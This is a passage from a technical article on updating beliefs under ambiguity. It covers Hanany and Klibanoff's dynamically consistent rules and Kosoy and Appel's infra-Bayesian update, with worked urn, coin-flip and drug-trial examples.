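A sure payment of $x$ on "not yellow" counts as $5x/9$ in one case and $7x/9$ in the other, because "not yellow" was more likely in the second case. In a smooth model of the updated beliefs, the same payment would have equal expected utility in both cases.

The rule preserves some classes of preferences. Probabilistically sophisticated preferences stay probabilistically sophisticated, and for them the rule amounts to applying Bayes' rule to beliefs while changing the attitude to risk. Eichberger and Grant found another such class, whose preferences are quadratic in probabilities and can be ambiguity averse. But the rule does not preserve the classes of preferences that economists use most to model ambiguity.

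### Updating only priors that support the plan

For maxmin agents, Hanany and Klibanoff proposed a way to preserve both the plan and the class. The agent applies Bayes' rule to a subset of its priors, and the subset depends on the plan and on the available options. A prior supports the plan $g$ if, under that prior, no feasible act that agrees with $g$ outside $E$ has a higher expected utility than $g$. At least one prior does so when the agent can randomise between its options. The agent picks a supporting prior $r$ and keeps its update. It may also keep the update of any other prior $q$ in its set for which

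$$E_q[g \mid E] \ge E_r[g \mid E],$$

as long as the resulting set is closed and convex.

This preserves the plan. No retained prior gives $g$ a lower conditional expectation than $r$ does, so $g$ is now worth $E_r[g \mid E]$. A feasible alternative $f$ that agrees with $g$ outside $E$ is worth at most $E_r[f \mid E]$, because $r$ is one of the retained priors. Since $r$ supports $g$, $E_r[f \mid E]$ is no more than $E_r[g \mid E]$. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that no other way of applying Bayes' rule to some of the priors is dynamically consistent in their sense.

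In the urn example, when yellow pays 0, the priors that support the plan are those with at most 40 red balls. Updating all of them gives black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7. When yellow pays 1, the supporting priors are those with at least 40 red balls, and updating them gives black a probability between 4/9 and 1/2. These are the largest sets the agent can keep.

| Yellow pays | P(black given not yellow) | Black | Red | Coin toss |
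|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 to 4/7 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/9 to 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The planned bet is still best in each tree, but it now ties with the coin toss, which was strictly worse before the news. A smaller set of priors can break the tie. For example, when yellow pays 0, keeping only the prior with 30 red balls makes black worth 4/7.

The two ranges share the probability 1/2, but the third option from the previous section, which pays 19/36 on "not yellow", removes the overlap. The ranges become 19/36 to 4/7 when yellow pays 0, and 4/9 to 17/36 when yellow pays 1.

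The update may also have to depend on the menu of alternatives, even when the plan stays the same. Suppose yellow pays 1/2, and the plan pays 3/4 on black and 1/2 on red. One menu lets the agent trade 0.03 on black for 0.04 on red, in either direction. A second menu lets it trade 0.05 on black for 0.04 on red, also in either direction. Before the news, none of these trades improves the plan, because the agent gives red a weight of 1/4 when its payoff rises above yellow's and 5/12 when it falls below. After the news, the maxmin agent values nearby acts with a single probability of black, the lowest one it has kept, so it will reject both directions of a trade only if the trade exactly breaks even. That probability must be 4/7 for the first menu and 4/9 for the second. Prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating don't depend on the menu, so under either rule the agent will abandon some plans.

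Hanany and Klibanoff show that the update need not depend on options that differ from the plan outside $E$, or on options that are worse on $E$ than another feasible one. It also need not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent chose, but removing this dependence may require discarding more priors. In one of their examples with three states, the probability of one state can range from 0.125 to 0.6 after one choice, and from 0.6 to 7/9 after another equally good choice. An update that is the same after both choices must assign that state a probability of exactly 0.6. If the prior set is rectangular for the news, their rule with the largest updated sets discards no priors and coincides with prior-by-prior updating.

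### The same approach with penalties and averages

In 2008, Hanany and Klibanoff extended the approach to nearly all ambiguity-averse preferences. Some probability on $E$ must support both the plan $g$ against the feasible alternatives and the agent's updated indifference curve at $g$. For variational preferences with an updated penalty $c'$, it is enough that some $q$ minimises $E_q[g] + c'(q)$ and gives no feasible alternative a higher expected utility than $g$. Any feasible alternative $f$ is then worth at most $E_q[f] + c'(q)$, which is no more than $E_q[g] + c'(q)$, the value of $g$.

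After Li's update, for example, the penalised urn agent values both bets at less than 1/2, so it abandons both plans for a coin toss worth 1/2. It can keep the plans by adding an infinite penalty to every probability of black below 1/2 when yellow pays 0, and to every probability above 1/2 when yellow pays 1. The planned bet is then worth 1/2 in each tree, the same as the toss, and the preferences are still variational. For multiplier preferences, Hanany and Klibanoff find that a large set of dynamically consistent rules leads to the familiar result of applying Bayes' rule to the reference distribution.

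Their smooth rule changes the weights on the scenarios without removing any. If $\mu(\pi)$ is the agent's weight on a distribution $\pi$, the new weight is proportional to

$$\mu(\pi)\,\pi(E)\,\frac{\phi'(E_\pi[g])}{\phi'(E_\pi[g \mid E])}.$$

The first two factors are Bayes' rule. The fraction corrects for the change in how much the agent cares about an extra unit of utility in that scenario. In the 90-ball example with $\gamma = 1$, Bayes' rule would give the scenario with 20 red balls a weight of 0.417 in both trees, so the agent would rank black and red the same way in both. The smooth rule gives it 0.459 when yellow pays 0 and 0.376 when yellow pays 1, which is enough to preserve both plans. The smooth rule is the only dynamically consistent rule in a broad class of reweightings of Bayes' rule that Hanany and Klibanoff define.

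### Why a maxmin update cannot preserve the whole ranking

These rules protect only the plan the agent chose, while the Machina–Schmeidler rule protects the agent's earlier ranking of every pair of acts that agree with the plan outside $E$. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) prove that no update can preserve all these rankings for maxmin agents in general if the updated preferences must also be maxmin. This holds even if the new probabilities need not come from the old priors by Bayes' rule.

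Their proof uses the urn with larger payoffs, which dividing by ten would bring back to the usual scale. Yellow always pays 1. The agent can choose any payoffs $b$ on black and $r$ on red that are not negative and satisfy $4b + 3r \le 29$. Before the news, twelve times the value of such an act is

$$4b + 3r + 5 \;\text{ if } r \ge 1, \qquad 4b + 5r + 3 \;\text{ if } r \le 1.$$

The agent chooses (5, 3, 1), which scores 34, the highest possible. The last column gives the value after the news if the relevant probability of black is 4/7.

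| Act | Score before the news | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 34 | 29/7 |
| (17/4, 4, 1) | 34 | 29/7 |
| (23/4, 2, 1) | 34 | 29/7 |
| (4, 3, 1) | 30 | 25/7 |
| (27/4, 0, 1) | 30 | 27/7 |

All five acts pay more on black than on red. A maxmin agent that considers only these two colours therefore values them all with the same probability of black, the lowest in its updated set. The agent prefers (17/4, 4, 1) to its plan if that probability is below 4/7, and (23/4, 2, 1) if it is above 4/7, so it keeps its plan only if the probability is exactly 4/7. But at 4/7 it prefers (27/4, 0, 1) to (4, 3, 1), although it was indifferent between them before the news.

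The conflict arises for the same reason that intermediate fillers fail. With yellow fixed at 1, the weights in the original ranking change where red pays 1. The weights in a maxmin ranking of black and red can change only where the two pay equally. All five acts lie on one side of that line, but (27/4, 0, 1) lies beyond the point where the original weights change.

Weaker demands also fail. Suppose that if the plan was at least as good as some act before the news, feasible or not, the update only has to keep it at least as good afterwards. The act (31/4, 0, 1) scored 34 before the news, the same as the plan, but afterwards it is worth 31/7 and the plan is worth 29/7. An update also can't always keep a strict preference strict. If the agent can choose (1, 2, 1), (3, 0, 1) or any mixture of them, the even mixture (2, 1, 1) is strictly best beforehand. To keep it optimal, the lowest probability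 of black must be 1/2, but then another mixture, (3/2, 3/2, 1), is equally good.

Hanany and Klibanoff defend the weaker requirement by pointing out that an agent can reverse only a plan it has made, so changes in the ranking of rejected acts do not lead it to abandon anything. This is convincing when the agent knows all its options in advance. But suppose the options in the table become unavailable after the news, and the agent has to choose between (4, 3, 1) and (6.7, 0, 1). It originally preferred (4, 3, 1), with a score of 30 against 29.8, but now it prefers (6.7, 0, 1). A defender can answer that the agent should have planned for this possibility, but the agent could have done so only if it had foreseen it.

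A maxmin agent that wants dynamic consistency for every event therefore has two choices. It can remain a maxmin agent and preserve only its best plan, but then its update must depend on the options it had. Or it can preserve its whole ranking of acts that agree with the plan outside $E$. This update requires only its original preferences and the plan's payoffs outside $E$, but the updated preferences are generally not maxmin, as is also the case under the infra-Bayesian update.

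## The infra-Bayesian update, step by step

Infra-Bayesianism allows updated preferences that are not maxmin by using a class of beliefs wide enough to represent them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor) introduced it in 2020 for agents that learn by acting in an environment too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Such an agent can still learn a regularity in the environment, for instance that every other bit the environment outputs is 0. A hypothesis of this kind is a set of probability distributions.

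nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, accordingly classes it as a theory of reinforcement learning based on imprecise probability. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the learning theory, but the update rule can be explained without it.

### Why a set of probabilities is not enough

Kosoy and Appel motivate their rule with a coin flip. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". There are two hypotheses about the agent's payoff. Under Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under Reverse Heads, it gets 1/2 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two hypotheses and judges its options by whichever hypothesis is worse for them.

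After tails, saying "tails" is best under Copy and makes no difference under Reverse Heads, so the agent plans to do that. Its answer after heads then determines the expected utility of the whole plan:

| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "Tails" | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

If we leave randomised answers aside, as Kosoy and Appel do, the best plan is to say "tails" both times. Once the coin lands heads, each answer yields 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so an agent that updates prior by prior is indifferent between them. Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't help, because heads had probability 1/2 under both hypotheses.

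The preference for "tails" came from the branch that did not happen. That branch contributes 1/2 to the plan's expected utility under Copy and 1/4 under Reverse Heads. If the agent keeps these two numbers and adds them to what it can still get, it recovers the table and says "tails".

### A-measures and infradistributions

An a-measure (short for affine measure) stores such a number as part of a pair $(m, b)$, where $m$ is a non-negative measure whose total need not be 1 and $b$ is a non-negative constant. The value of an act $f$ under an a-measure is $m(f) + b$, where $m(f)$ is the sum of the act's payoffs weighted by $m$. A probability distribution is an a-measure with a total of 1 and a constant of 0. After heads, each hypothesis about the coin becomes an a-measure with a total of 1/2, and the constants are 1/2 and 1/4.

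An infradistribution is a set $H$ of such pairs, and it values an act by its worst member:

$$h(f) = \min_{(m,b) \in H} \left\{ m(f) + b \right\}.$$

The set must be closed, convex and normalised. Normalisation means $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$, where 0 and 1 are the acts that pay those amounts in every state. A prior set satisfies these conditions with every constant at zero. Variational preferences also fit, with each distribution's penalty as its constant. Infinitely many states require further continuity conditions, which don't affect the steps below.

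Two different sets can give every act the same value. To represent each belief by a single set, Kosoy and Appel add every pair that would never lower the minimum. Some of the added pairs have a negative measure on some states, with a constant large enough to offset it when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. These are the generalised a-measures in the definition of an infradistribution. They never determine a value by themselves, because for each one the set also contains an ordinary a-measure that gives every act a value at least as low.

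The function $h$ carries the same information as the set. Kosoy and Appel prove that $h$ is monotone (raising a payoff never lowers an act's value) and concave, and that every monotone, concave and normalised function that is suitably continuous comes from exactly one infradistribution. The set consists of all pairs $(m, b)$ with $m(f) + b \ge h(f)$ for every act $f$. Concavity means that a mixture of two acts is worth at least the same mixture of their values, which amounts to a preference for hedging. If $h$ is linear, the belief is a single probability distribution.

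### Four operations on each pair

The update needs the event $E$ and an off-history utility $g$, which gives the payoff in each state outside $E$. It then changes every pair $(m, b)$ in the set as follows:

1. Cut $m$ down to $E$ by deleting the measure it gives to states outside $E$.
2. Add to $b$ the expected value that the deleted part would have given, which is the sum of $g$ over the states outside $E$, weighted by $m$.
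3. Find the smallest constant that any pair now has, and subtract it from all of them.
4. Multiply every measure and every constant by one common factor, chosen so that a sure payoff of 1 on $E$ is worth 1.

In the urn example, $E$ is "not yellow" and $g$ is whatever yellow pays. We need to follow only the priors with 30 and 50 red balls, since the others are averages of these two. The table lists the measure on black and red (and on yellow at the start), then the constant, for the tree where yellow pays 1.

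| Step | 30 red balls | 50 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/3, 1/4, 5/12), 0 | (1/3, 5/12, 1/4), 0 |
| Cut down to "not yellow" | (1/3, 1/4), 0 | (1/3, 5/12), 0 |
| Add the value of yellow | (1/3, 1/4), 5/12 | (1/3, 5/12), 1/4 |
| Subtract 1/4 | (1/3, 1/4), 1/6 | (1/3, 5/12), 0 |
| Divide by 3/4 | (4/9, 1/3), 2/9 | (4/9, 5/9), 0 |

A bet on black is worth 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 under the first pair and 4/9 under the second, so its value is 4/9. A bet on red is worth 5/9 under both, so the agent bets on red, as it planned.

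When yellow pays 0, the update adds and subtracts nothing, and the common divisor is 7/12. The two pairs become (4/7, 3/7) and (4/7, 5/7), both with a constant of 0. Black is worth 4/7 and red 3/7, so the agent bets on black, again as planned. In both trees it still rejects the coin toss, which is worth 1/2.

The second measure in that tree adds up to 9/7. Prior-by-prior updating would have divided each measure by its own total, erasing the fact that "not yellow" was more likely with 50 red balls. The infra-Bayesian update preserves this difference by dividing both measures by the same number.

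In each tree, one pair determines all the values. When yellow pays 0, the pair (4/7, 5/7) is never lower than (4/7, 3/7). When yellow pays 1, the 30-ball pair equals the 50-ball pair plus a measure of −2/9 on red and a constant of 2/9. This addition is never negative while red pays at most 1, so the 30-ball pair never lowers the minimum. The addition is also a generalised a-measure. The updated belief therefore amounts to a single probability distribution in both trees, but the constants affect the agent's choices when yellow pays strictly between 0 and 1.

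### The same update as a formula

After the first two operations, a pair values an act $f$ on $E$ at $m(f_E g) + b$, which is exactly what the original pair gave the glued act $f_E g$. The minimum over all pairs is therefore $h(f_E g)$. The third operation subtracts $h(0_E g)$, the value of getting 0 throughout $E$ and $g$ elsewhere, and the fourth rescales:

$$h(f \mid E, g) = \frac{h(f_E g) - h(0_E g)}{h(1_E g) - h(0_E g)}.$$

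Only the first term of the numerator depends on $f$. So if the denominator is positive, the agent ranks acts on $E$ as it did before the update, with each act completed by $g$ outside $E$. When $g$ contains the payoffs of the agent's own plan, this is the Machina–Schmeidler ranking, so the update preserves the plan and the order of any two alternatives that agree with the plan outside $E$. In the earlier example, a maxmin update reversed the order of (4, 3, 1) and (6.7, 0, 1). With the payoffs divided by ten to fit the scale, an infra-Bayesian agent would still prefer the first.

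For a single probability $\mu$, the contribution from outside $E$ appears in all four terms and cancels. This leaves the ordinary conditional expectation, $\mu(f_E 0)/\mu(E)$, whatever $g$ is.

The formula also applies to beliefs with constants from the start. The penalised urn agent values the four bets as the maxmin agent does. By the same calculation, $h(0_E g)$ is 0 or 1/4 and the denominator is 7/12 or 3/4, depending on what yellow pays, so the updated bets are again worth 4/7 and 3/7 in one tree and 4/9 and 5/9 in the other. Under Li's update, the same agent bet on black in both trees.

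### What is at stake in the event

The denominator, which Kosoy and Appel write as $P^g_h(E)$, replaces the probability of $E$ in Bayes' rule. It equals the agent's prospects if it gets 1 throughout $E$ and $g$ elsewhere, minus its prospects if it gets 0 throughout $E$ and $g$ elsewhere. It therefore measures how much is at stake in $E$, and it depends on $g$. If yellow pays $y$, the stake in "not yellow" is $7/12 + y/6$, which rises from the lowest probability of "not yellow" at $y = 0$ to the highest at $y = 1$.

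Rearranging the formula gives the counterpart of the way a single probability splits a plan's value:

$$h(f_E g) = h(0_E g) + P^g_h(E)\, h(f \mid E, g).$$

For the planned bet on red when yellow pays 1, this is 2/3 = 1/4 + 3/4 × 5/9.

If the stake is zero, the formula divides by zero and the update fails. In that case the worst case is the same whatever the agent receives on $E$. Let $(m, b)$ be the worst pair for $1_E g$. The stake is at least $m(E)$, so it can be zero only if that pair gives $E$ no measure. This failure resembles conditioning on an event of probability zero, but it can happen even if most of the priors gave the event a high probability.

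Suppose an agent thinks there could be any number of red balls from 0 to 80, and learns that the ball drawn is red. With $g = 0$, the stake is the lowest probability of red. This is 0 because a single prior has no red balls, so the update fails. With $g = 1$, the stake is the highest probability of red, 2/3, and the update works.

### The two extreme values of $g$

For a plain prior set $C$ and $g = 0$, the subtracted term is zero and the formula becomes

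$$h(f \mid E, 0) = \frac{\min_{\mu \in C} \mu(f_E 0)}{\min_{\mu \in C} \mu(E)}.$$

This is a ratio of two minima, which can come from different priors, while prior-by-prior updating takes the minimum of the ratios. If $\mu$ is the prior that minimises the numerator, the numerator equals $\mu(E)$ times the conditional expectation under $\mu$. Each factor is at least its minimum over the priors, so the infra-Bayesian value is never lower than the prior-by-prior value. On the urn, it is higher for black (4/7 against 4/9) and the same for red. For bets on events, the formula is the optimistic rule.

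With $g = 1$, the value of $1_E g$ is 1. A bet on an event $A$ inside $E$, once glued, pays 1 on $A \cup E^c$, so the formula becomes the Dempster–Shafer rule. For any act, the formula is equivalent to

$$h(f \mid E, 1) = 1 - \frac{\max_{\mu \in C} \mu\big((1 - f)_E 0\big)}{\max_{\mu \in C} \mu(E)}.$$

The numerator is the largest expected shortfall from the best payoff. A prior that gave $E$ a low probability can contribute little to that shortfall, so it has little influence on the updated value.

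The earlier drug example shows how far apart the two choices can be. The cure rate is 3/4 or 1/4, the agent has no information about which, and $n$ patients in a row recover. An act pays $u$ if the rate is high and $v$ if it is low. The high rate gave the observations a probability of $(3/4)^n$ and the low rate $(1/4)^n$. Substituting these into the two formulas gives

$$h(f \mid E, 0) = \min\{3^n u,\; v\}, \qquad h(f \mid E, 1) = \min\left\{u,\; 1 - \frac{1 - v}{3^n}\right\}.$$

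With $g = 1$, the low rate soon stops mattering. A bet on the high rate is worth nothing at first, 2/3 after one recovery and 8/9 after two. The agent starts in complete ignorance and learns without a threshold, but more gradually than under strict maximum likelihood. The two rules differ here because this prior set is not the core of a convex capacity.

With $g = 0$, the agent increasingly judges acts by how well they do if the cure rate is low, even though the recoveries are evidence against a low rate. This is correct by the agent's earlier valuation. If it gets nothing unless all $n$ patients recover, its total prospects are very poor under a low cure rate, so it improves its worst case by doing better under that rate. But $g = 0$ describes badly an agent that only wants to act on its evidence. Kosoy and Appel note that $g = 0$ gives the closest analogies to ordinary probability theory,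 but they consider the behaviour under $g = 1$ more sensible for an agent that does not care about the other branches.

### Observations that are not certain

Kosoy and Appel also allow a fuzzy event, a function $L$ that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. It can represent how likely each state was to produce the observation. The glued act then mixes the two payoffs in every state:

$$f \star_L g = L f + (1 - L) g.$$

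The update formula is the same, except that $f \star_L g$ replaces $f_E g$. If $L$ is 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere, this is the update on $E$.

To justify this, Kosoy and Appel add to each state a record of whether the agent made the observation, with $L$ as the probability that it did. They then update in the ordinary way on the record being "yes", and $g$ gives the payoff in each state if the record is "no". They also have a technical reason for using fuzzy events. On an infinite state space, their basic theory assigns values only to continuous acts, and switching abruptly from $f$ to $g$ at the edge of an event can create a jump, which a continuous $L$ avoids. Observing a finite history of actions and observations causes no such problem if there are finitely many possibilities at each step.

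In the urn example, suppose the announcer always says "not yellow" when the ball is black or red, and mistakenly says it a quarter of the time when the ball is yellow. Then $L$ is 1 on black and red and 1/4 on yellow. A yellow ball still pays the same amount whether or not the agent hears the announcement.

| Yellow pays | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16/33 | 12/33 |
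| 1 | 19/39 | 23/39 |

The agent keeps both plans. Yellow's payoff now counts twice, once through $g$, which covers the case where the announcement had not come, and once through the bet itself, which covers the case where the announcement is mistaken, so the two values no longer add up to 1.

### One update after another

If the agent learns $E$ with off-history utility $g$, and then learns $F$ with off-history utility $g'$, the result is the same as a single update on $E \cap F$. That update's off-history utility is $g$ outside $E$ and $g'$ in the states of $E$ outside $F$. This holds because the first update only shifts and rescales the values of the glued acts, and the second takes a ratio of differences between those values, so the shift and scale cancel.

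For fuzzy events $L$ and $L'$, the combined event is the product $LL'$, and the combined off-history utility averages the two according to how much each observation removed:

$$\frac{(1 - L)\,g + L(1 - L')\,g'}{1 - LL'}.$$

If the off-history utility is the same throughout, the result of updating depends only on the combined event, so the agent can receive its news in any order. In the drug example with $g = 1$, a recovery followed by a failure leaves the two cure rates equally well supported. The value of every act is then $\min\{u, v\}$, as it was before the trial and as it would be if the failure came first.

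### Mixtures of hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent can also have ordinary probabilities for several hypotheses, each of which is itself an infradistribution. If hypothesis $i$ has probability $\zeta_i$ and values acts by $h_i$, the agent values an act at $\sum_i \zeta_i h_i(f)$. Kosoy and Appel prove that the update then has the shape of Bayes' theorem. Writing $P_i$ for the stake in $E$ under hypothesis $i$,

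$$h(f \mid E, g) = \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i P_i\, h_i(f \mid E, g)}{\sum_i \zeta_i P_i}.$$

The agent updates each hypothesis separately and reweights it by its stake. This follows from splitting each $h_i(f_E g)$ into $h_i(0_E g) + P_i\,h_i(f \mid E, g)$, as above. The update subtracts the average of the first parts, so only the second parts remain.

Suppose the urn agent gives even odds to two hypotheses. The first is its usual prior set, with 30 to 50 red balls, and the second says there are exactly 40 red balls. Under the second hypothesis, the stake is 2/3 regardless of what yellow pays, because that hypothesis is a single probability.

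| Yellow pays | Stake under "30 to 50" | New probability of "30 to 50" | Value of black | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/12 | 7/15 | 8/15 | 7/15 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 9/17 | 8/17 | 9/17 |

The announcement "not yellow" counts slightly against the first hypothesis in one tree and slightly in favour of it in the other, even though the evidence is the same in both. The new weights reflect both how much the evidence supports each hypothesis and how much the agent's payoff on $E$ matters under that hypothesis.

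If a hypothesis implies that the agent gets 0 after $E$ whatever it does, the update eliminates that hypothesis, and the agent plans as if it were false. Kosoy and Appel see this as an advantage, because an agent with a broad range of hypotheses will not stop trying just because some of them imply that its choices no longer matter.

The agent may also be unsure what probabilities to give its hypotheses. A set of proofs for the theory, *lbit proofs 6 propositions 39 47*, covers the case where the probabilities themselves come from a set $W$. For each hypothesis, write $k_i = h_i(0_E g)$ for the value it assigns when the agent gets 0 throughout $E$. The updated value is then

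$$\frac{\min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i \left( P_i\, h_i(f \mid E, g) + k_i \right) - \min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i k_i}{\min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i \left( P_i + k_i \right) - \min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i k_i}.$$

The terms $k_i$ no longer cancel, because the worst weights may differ between minima. This happens in the basic urn example, where the two hypotheses are that there are 30 red balls and that there are 50, with no information about their probabilities. When yellow pays 1, the stakes are 7/12 and 3/4, and the $k_i$ are 5/12 and 1/4. A bet on black scores 3/4 under the first hypothesis and 7/12 under the second, so its updated value is (7/12 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 4/9, as before.

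### Who had the rule first

In 2020 Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that others, including the mathematician Shige Peng, had already studied sets of probabilities and nonlinear expectations, and said they had found this work after developing their own version. They said their two main innovations were adding constants and unnormalised measures to sets of probabilities to get a dynamically consistent update, and the connection to reinforcement learning.

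Kosoy later withdrew part of the first claim, writing that the correct update rule already appears in the 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. They express beliefs as rankings of actions, without a-measures or the function $h$, but Kosoy considers the result equivalent. By this account, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

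The formula supports the correction, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules rank acts by $h(f_E g)$ with a fixed $g$. Machina and Schmeidler proposed taking $g$ from the agent's own plan, which preserves both urn plans, and they also did so long before infra-Bayesianism.

Gilboa and Schmeidler needed extreme fillers to keep the agent in its class. In Kosoy and Appel's representation, updating an infradistribution with any $g$ gives another infradistribution, provided the stake is positive, so the agent can update it again or mix it with other hypotheses. Kosoy has since questioned how much this matters in practice and suggested that good learning algorithms may be more important than a good update rule.

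## Why conditioning a set of probabilities gives something more general

When yellow paid 0 or 1, the infra-Bayesian update turned the urn agent's prior set into a single probability distribution. If yellow pays anything in between, the result is no longer a set of probabilities. The table shows the update for the priors with 30 and 50 red balls when yellow pays 1/2. For each prior, it lists the measure on black and red, then the constant.

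| Step | 30 red balls | 50 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Cut down to "not yellow" | (1/3, 1/4), 0 | (1/3, 5/12), 0 |
| Add the value of yellow | (1/3, 1/4), 5/24 | (1/3, 5/12), 1/8 |
| Subtract 1/8 | (1/3, 1/4), 1/12 | (1/3, 5/12), 0 |
| Divide by 2/3 | (1/2, 3/8), 1/8 | (1/2, 5/8), 0 |

An act that pays $f_B$ on black and $f_R$ on red is now worth

$$h(f) = \tfrac{1}{2} f_B + \min\left\{ \tfrac{5}{8} f_R,\; \tfrac{3}{8} f_R + \tfrac{1}{8} \right\}.$$

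A bet on either colour is now worth 1/2, and a coin toss between the two bets, which pays 1/2 whatever the colour, is worth 9/16. Before the draw, the toss was worth 1/2 and each bet only 11/24, so the agent planned to toss the coin. The toss is still worth more, so the agent keeps its plan. Prior-by-prior updating would also have kept the plan, but it would have left the agent with a set of probabilities. No set of probabilities can value the toss at 9/16, because every probability distribution gives a sure payoff of 1/2 an expected utility of 1/2.

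The odd number comes from the scale. The update gives the value 0 to receiving nothing on "not yellow" and the value 1 to receiving 1 there, and places every other act between them. Before the news, sure payoffs of 0, 1/2 and 1 on "not yellow" made the whole act worth 3/24, 12/24 and 19/24. Raising the payoff from 0 to 1/2 therefore added 9/24, and raising it from 1/2 to 1 added 7/24, so the update values a sure 1/2 at 9/16. The two increases differ because the agent assumes the worst case, which gives "not yellow" probability 3/4 when it pays less than yellow and 7/12 when it pays more.

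The ranking itself fits neither the maxmin nor the variational model, as the earlier table for a filler of 1/2 showed, so a change of units cannot make it fit. If we described each act by the sure payoff that is equally good, black and red would each be worth 4/9 and the toss 1/2, but the ranking would stay the same.

The updated ranking does belong to the broadest class that Li studies, uncertainty-averse preferences. Apart from standard conditions, this class requires only uncertainty aversion, which still holds when every act has the same yellow payoff.

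### Unequal totals and unequal constants

Two features of a prior set take the updated belief outside the maxmin class. The priors may give $E$ different probabilities, so the measures left after the update have different totals (here 7/8 and 9/8). They may also give the discarded branch different expected values, so the constants differ (here 1/8 and 0). In the urn, the number of red balls affects both the probability and the expected value, but either can differ between priors without the other.

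With $g = 0$ the discarded branch is worth nothing, so every constant stays at zero and only the totals can differ. Take three states, let $E$ be the first two, and let the prior set consist of all averages of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Cutting down to $E$ leaves (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.6). Dividing both by the smaller total, 0.5, gives (1, 0) and (0.4, 1.2), so

$$h(f) = \min\{ f_1,\; 0.4 f_1 + 1.2 f_2 \}.$$

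Sure payoffs now have their ordinary values, but the preference is still not maxmin. The act (1, 1/2) is worth 1, the same as a sure 1, and it is an equal mixture of (1, 0) and a sure 1. Mixing two acts with the same constant in the same proportion does not change how a maxmin agent ranks them, so a maxmin agent would have to value (1, 0) as much as a sure 1, but here it is worth only 0.4.

Economists have studied preferences of this form under the name of confidence preferences. In Li's notation, apart from a shortened symbol, they value an act at

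$$V(f) = \min_p \frac{E_p[f]}{\varphi(p)},$$

where the confidence $\varphi(p)$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for at least one distribution. Low confidence makes the quotient larger, so a distribution in which the agent has little confidence seldom determines the minimum. If the agent starts with a plain prior set and $g = 0$, its confidence in an updated prior is the lowest probability that any prior gave $E$, divided by the probability that this prior gave $E$. In the example, the distribution (1, 0) gets confidence 1, while (0.25, 0.75) gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The prior that made the event less likely ends up with more confidence.

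Li's own update for confidence preferences has the opposite tendency. It uses the same axiom as prior-by-prior updating, and gives a posterior $q$ the confidence

$$\varphi_E(q) = \max_{p:\,p(\cdot \mid E) = q} \left\{ 1 - \frac{1 - \varphi(p)}{p(E)} \right\},$$

where the maximum covers only priors for which the bracket is positive. A prior that starts with confidence 0.9 falls to 0.8 if it gave the event probability 1/2, and to 0.5 if it gave the event probability 1/5. Li's rule therefore treats a poor prediction as a reason for doubt, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent with $g = 0$ treats it as a reason for care, as it did in the drug example.

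Kosoy and Appel's coin flip gives an example with equal totals but unequal constants. After heads, Copy and Reverse Heads both had a total of 1/2, with constants of 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. Subtracting 1/4 from both constants, then dividing the totals and constants by 1/2, leaves both totals at 1 and the constants at 1/2 and 0. The agent then adds 1/2 to its payoff under Copy, compares the result with its payoff under Reverse Heads, and takes the lower figure. This is a variational preference with a penalty of 1/2 on Copy.

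The same thing happens whenever all the priors give $E$ the same positive probability $\pi$. The update of a plain set $C$ is then variational, and the constant attached to the update of a prior $\mu$ is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left( \mu(0_E g) - \min_{\nu \in C} \nu(0_E g) \right).$$

The bracketed term is the expected utility from the discarded branch under $\mu$ minus the lowest expected utility from that branch under any prior in the set.

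On the urn, the totals and constants both depend on what yellow pays. The constant of the 50-ball pair is always 0.

| Yellow pays | Total, 50 red balls | Total, 30 red balls | Constant, 30 red balls | Value of a sure 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/7 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 6/5 | 14/15 | 1/15 | 8/15 |
| 1/2 | 9/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 9/16 |
| 3/4 | 18/17 | 14/17 | 3/17 | 9/17 |
| 1 | 1 | 7/9 | 2/9 | 1/2 |

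### Where the preferences bend

We can draw the acts on "not yellow" as points in a square, with the payoff on black on the horizontal axis and the payoff on red on the vertical axis. Indifference curves are straight wherever the same prior remains the worst case, and they bend where the worst-case prior changes.

These curves have the same two slopes under prior-by-prior updating and the infra-Bayesian update. One unit of utility on red is worth 5/4 units on black if the worst case has 50 red balls, and 3/4 of a unit if it has 30. The two rules differ in where the curves bend from one slope to the other. After prior-by-prior updating, they bend on the diagonal, where red and black give the same utility, as they do for every maxmin agent that cares only about these two colours. After the infra-Bayesian update, they bend on a horizontal line, where red gives the same utility as yellow would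 have given.

The original urn explains the horizontal line. Its 40 black balls are fixed, so any extra red ball replaces a yellow one, which hurts the agent only if red pays less than yellow. An agent that has forgotten about yellow sees only that extra red balls reduce black's share, which hurts the agent when red pays less than black.

The rules can therefore rank acts that lie between the two lines differently. Suppose yellow would have paid 1/2, and the agent compares (0.9, 0.6) with (0.8, 0.7). Before the draw, the first was worth about 0.658 and the second 0.65. The infra-Bayesian update keeps this order, with values of 0.8 and 0.7875, but prior-by-prior updating reverses it, with values of about 0.733 and 0.744.

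When yellow pays 0 or 1, the horizontal line runs along the edge of the square. Only one exchange rate then applies inside the square, so the update gave a single probability in the two original trees.

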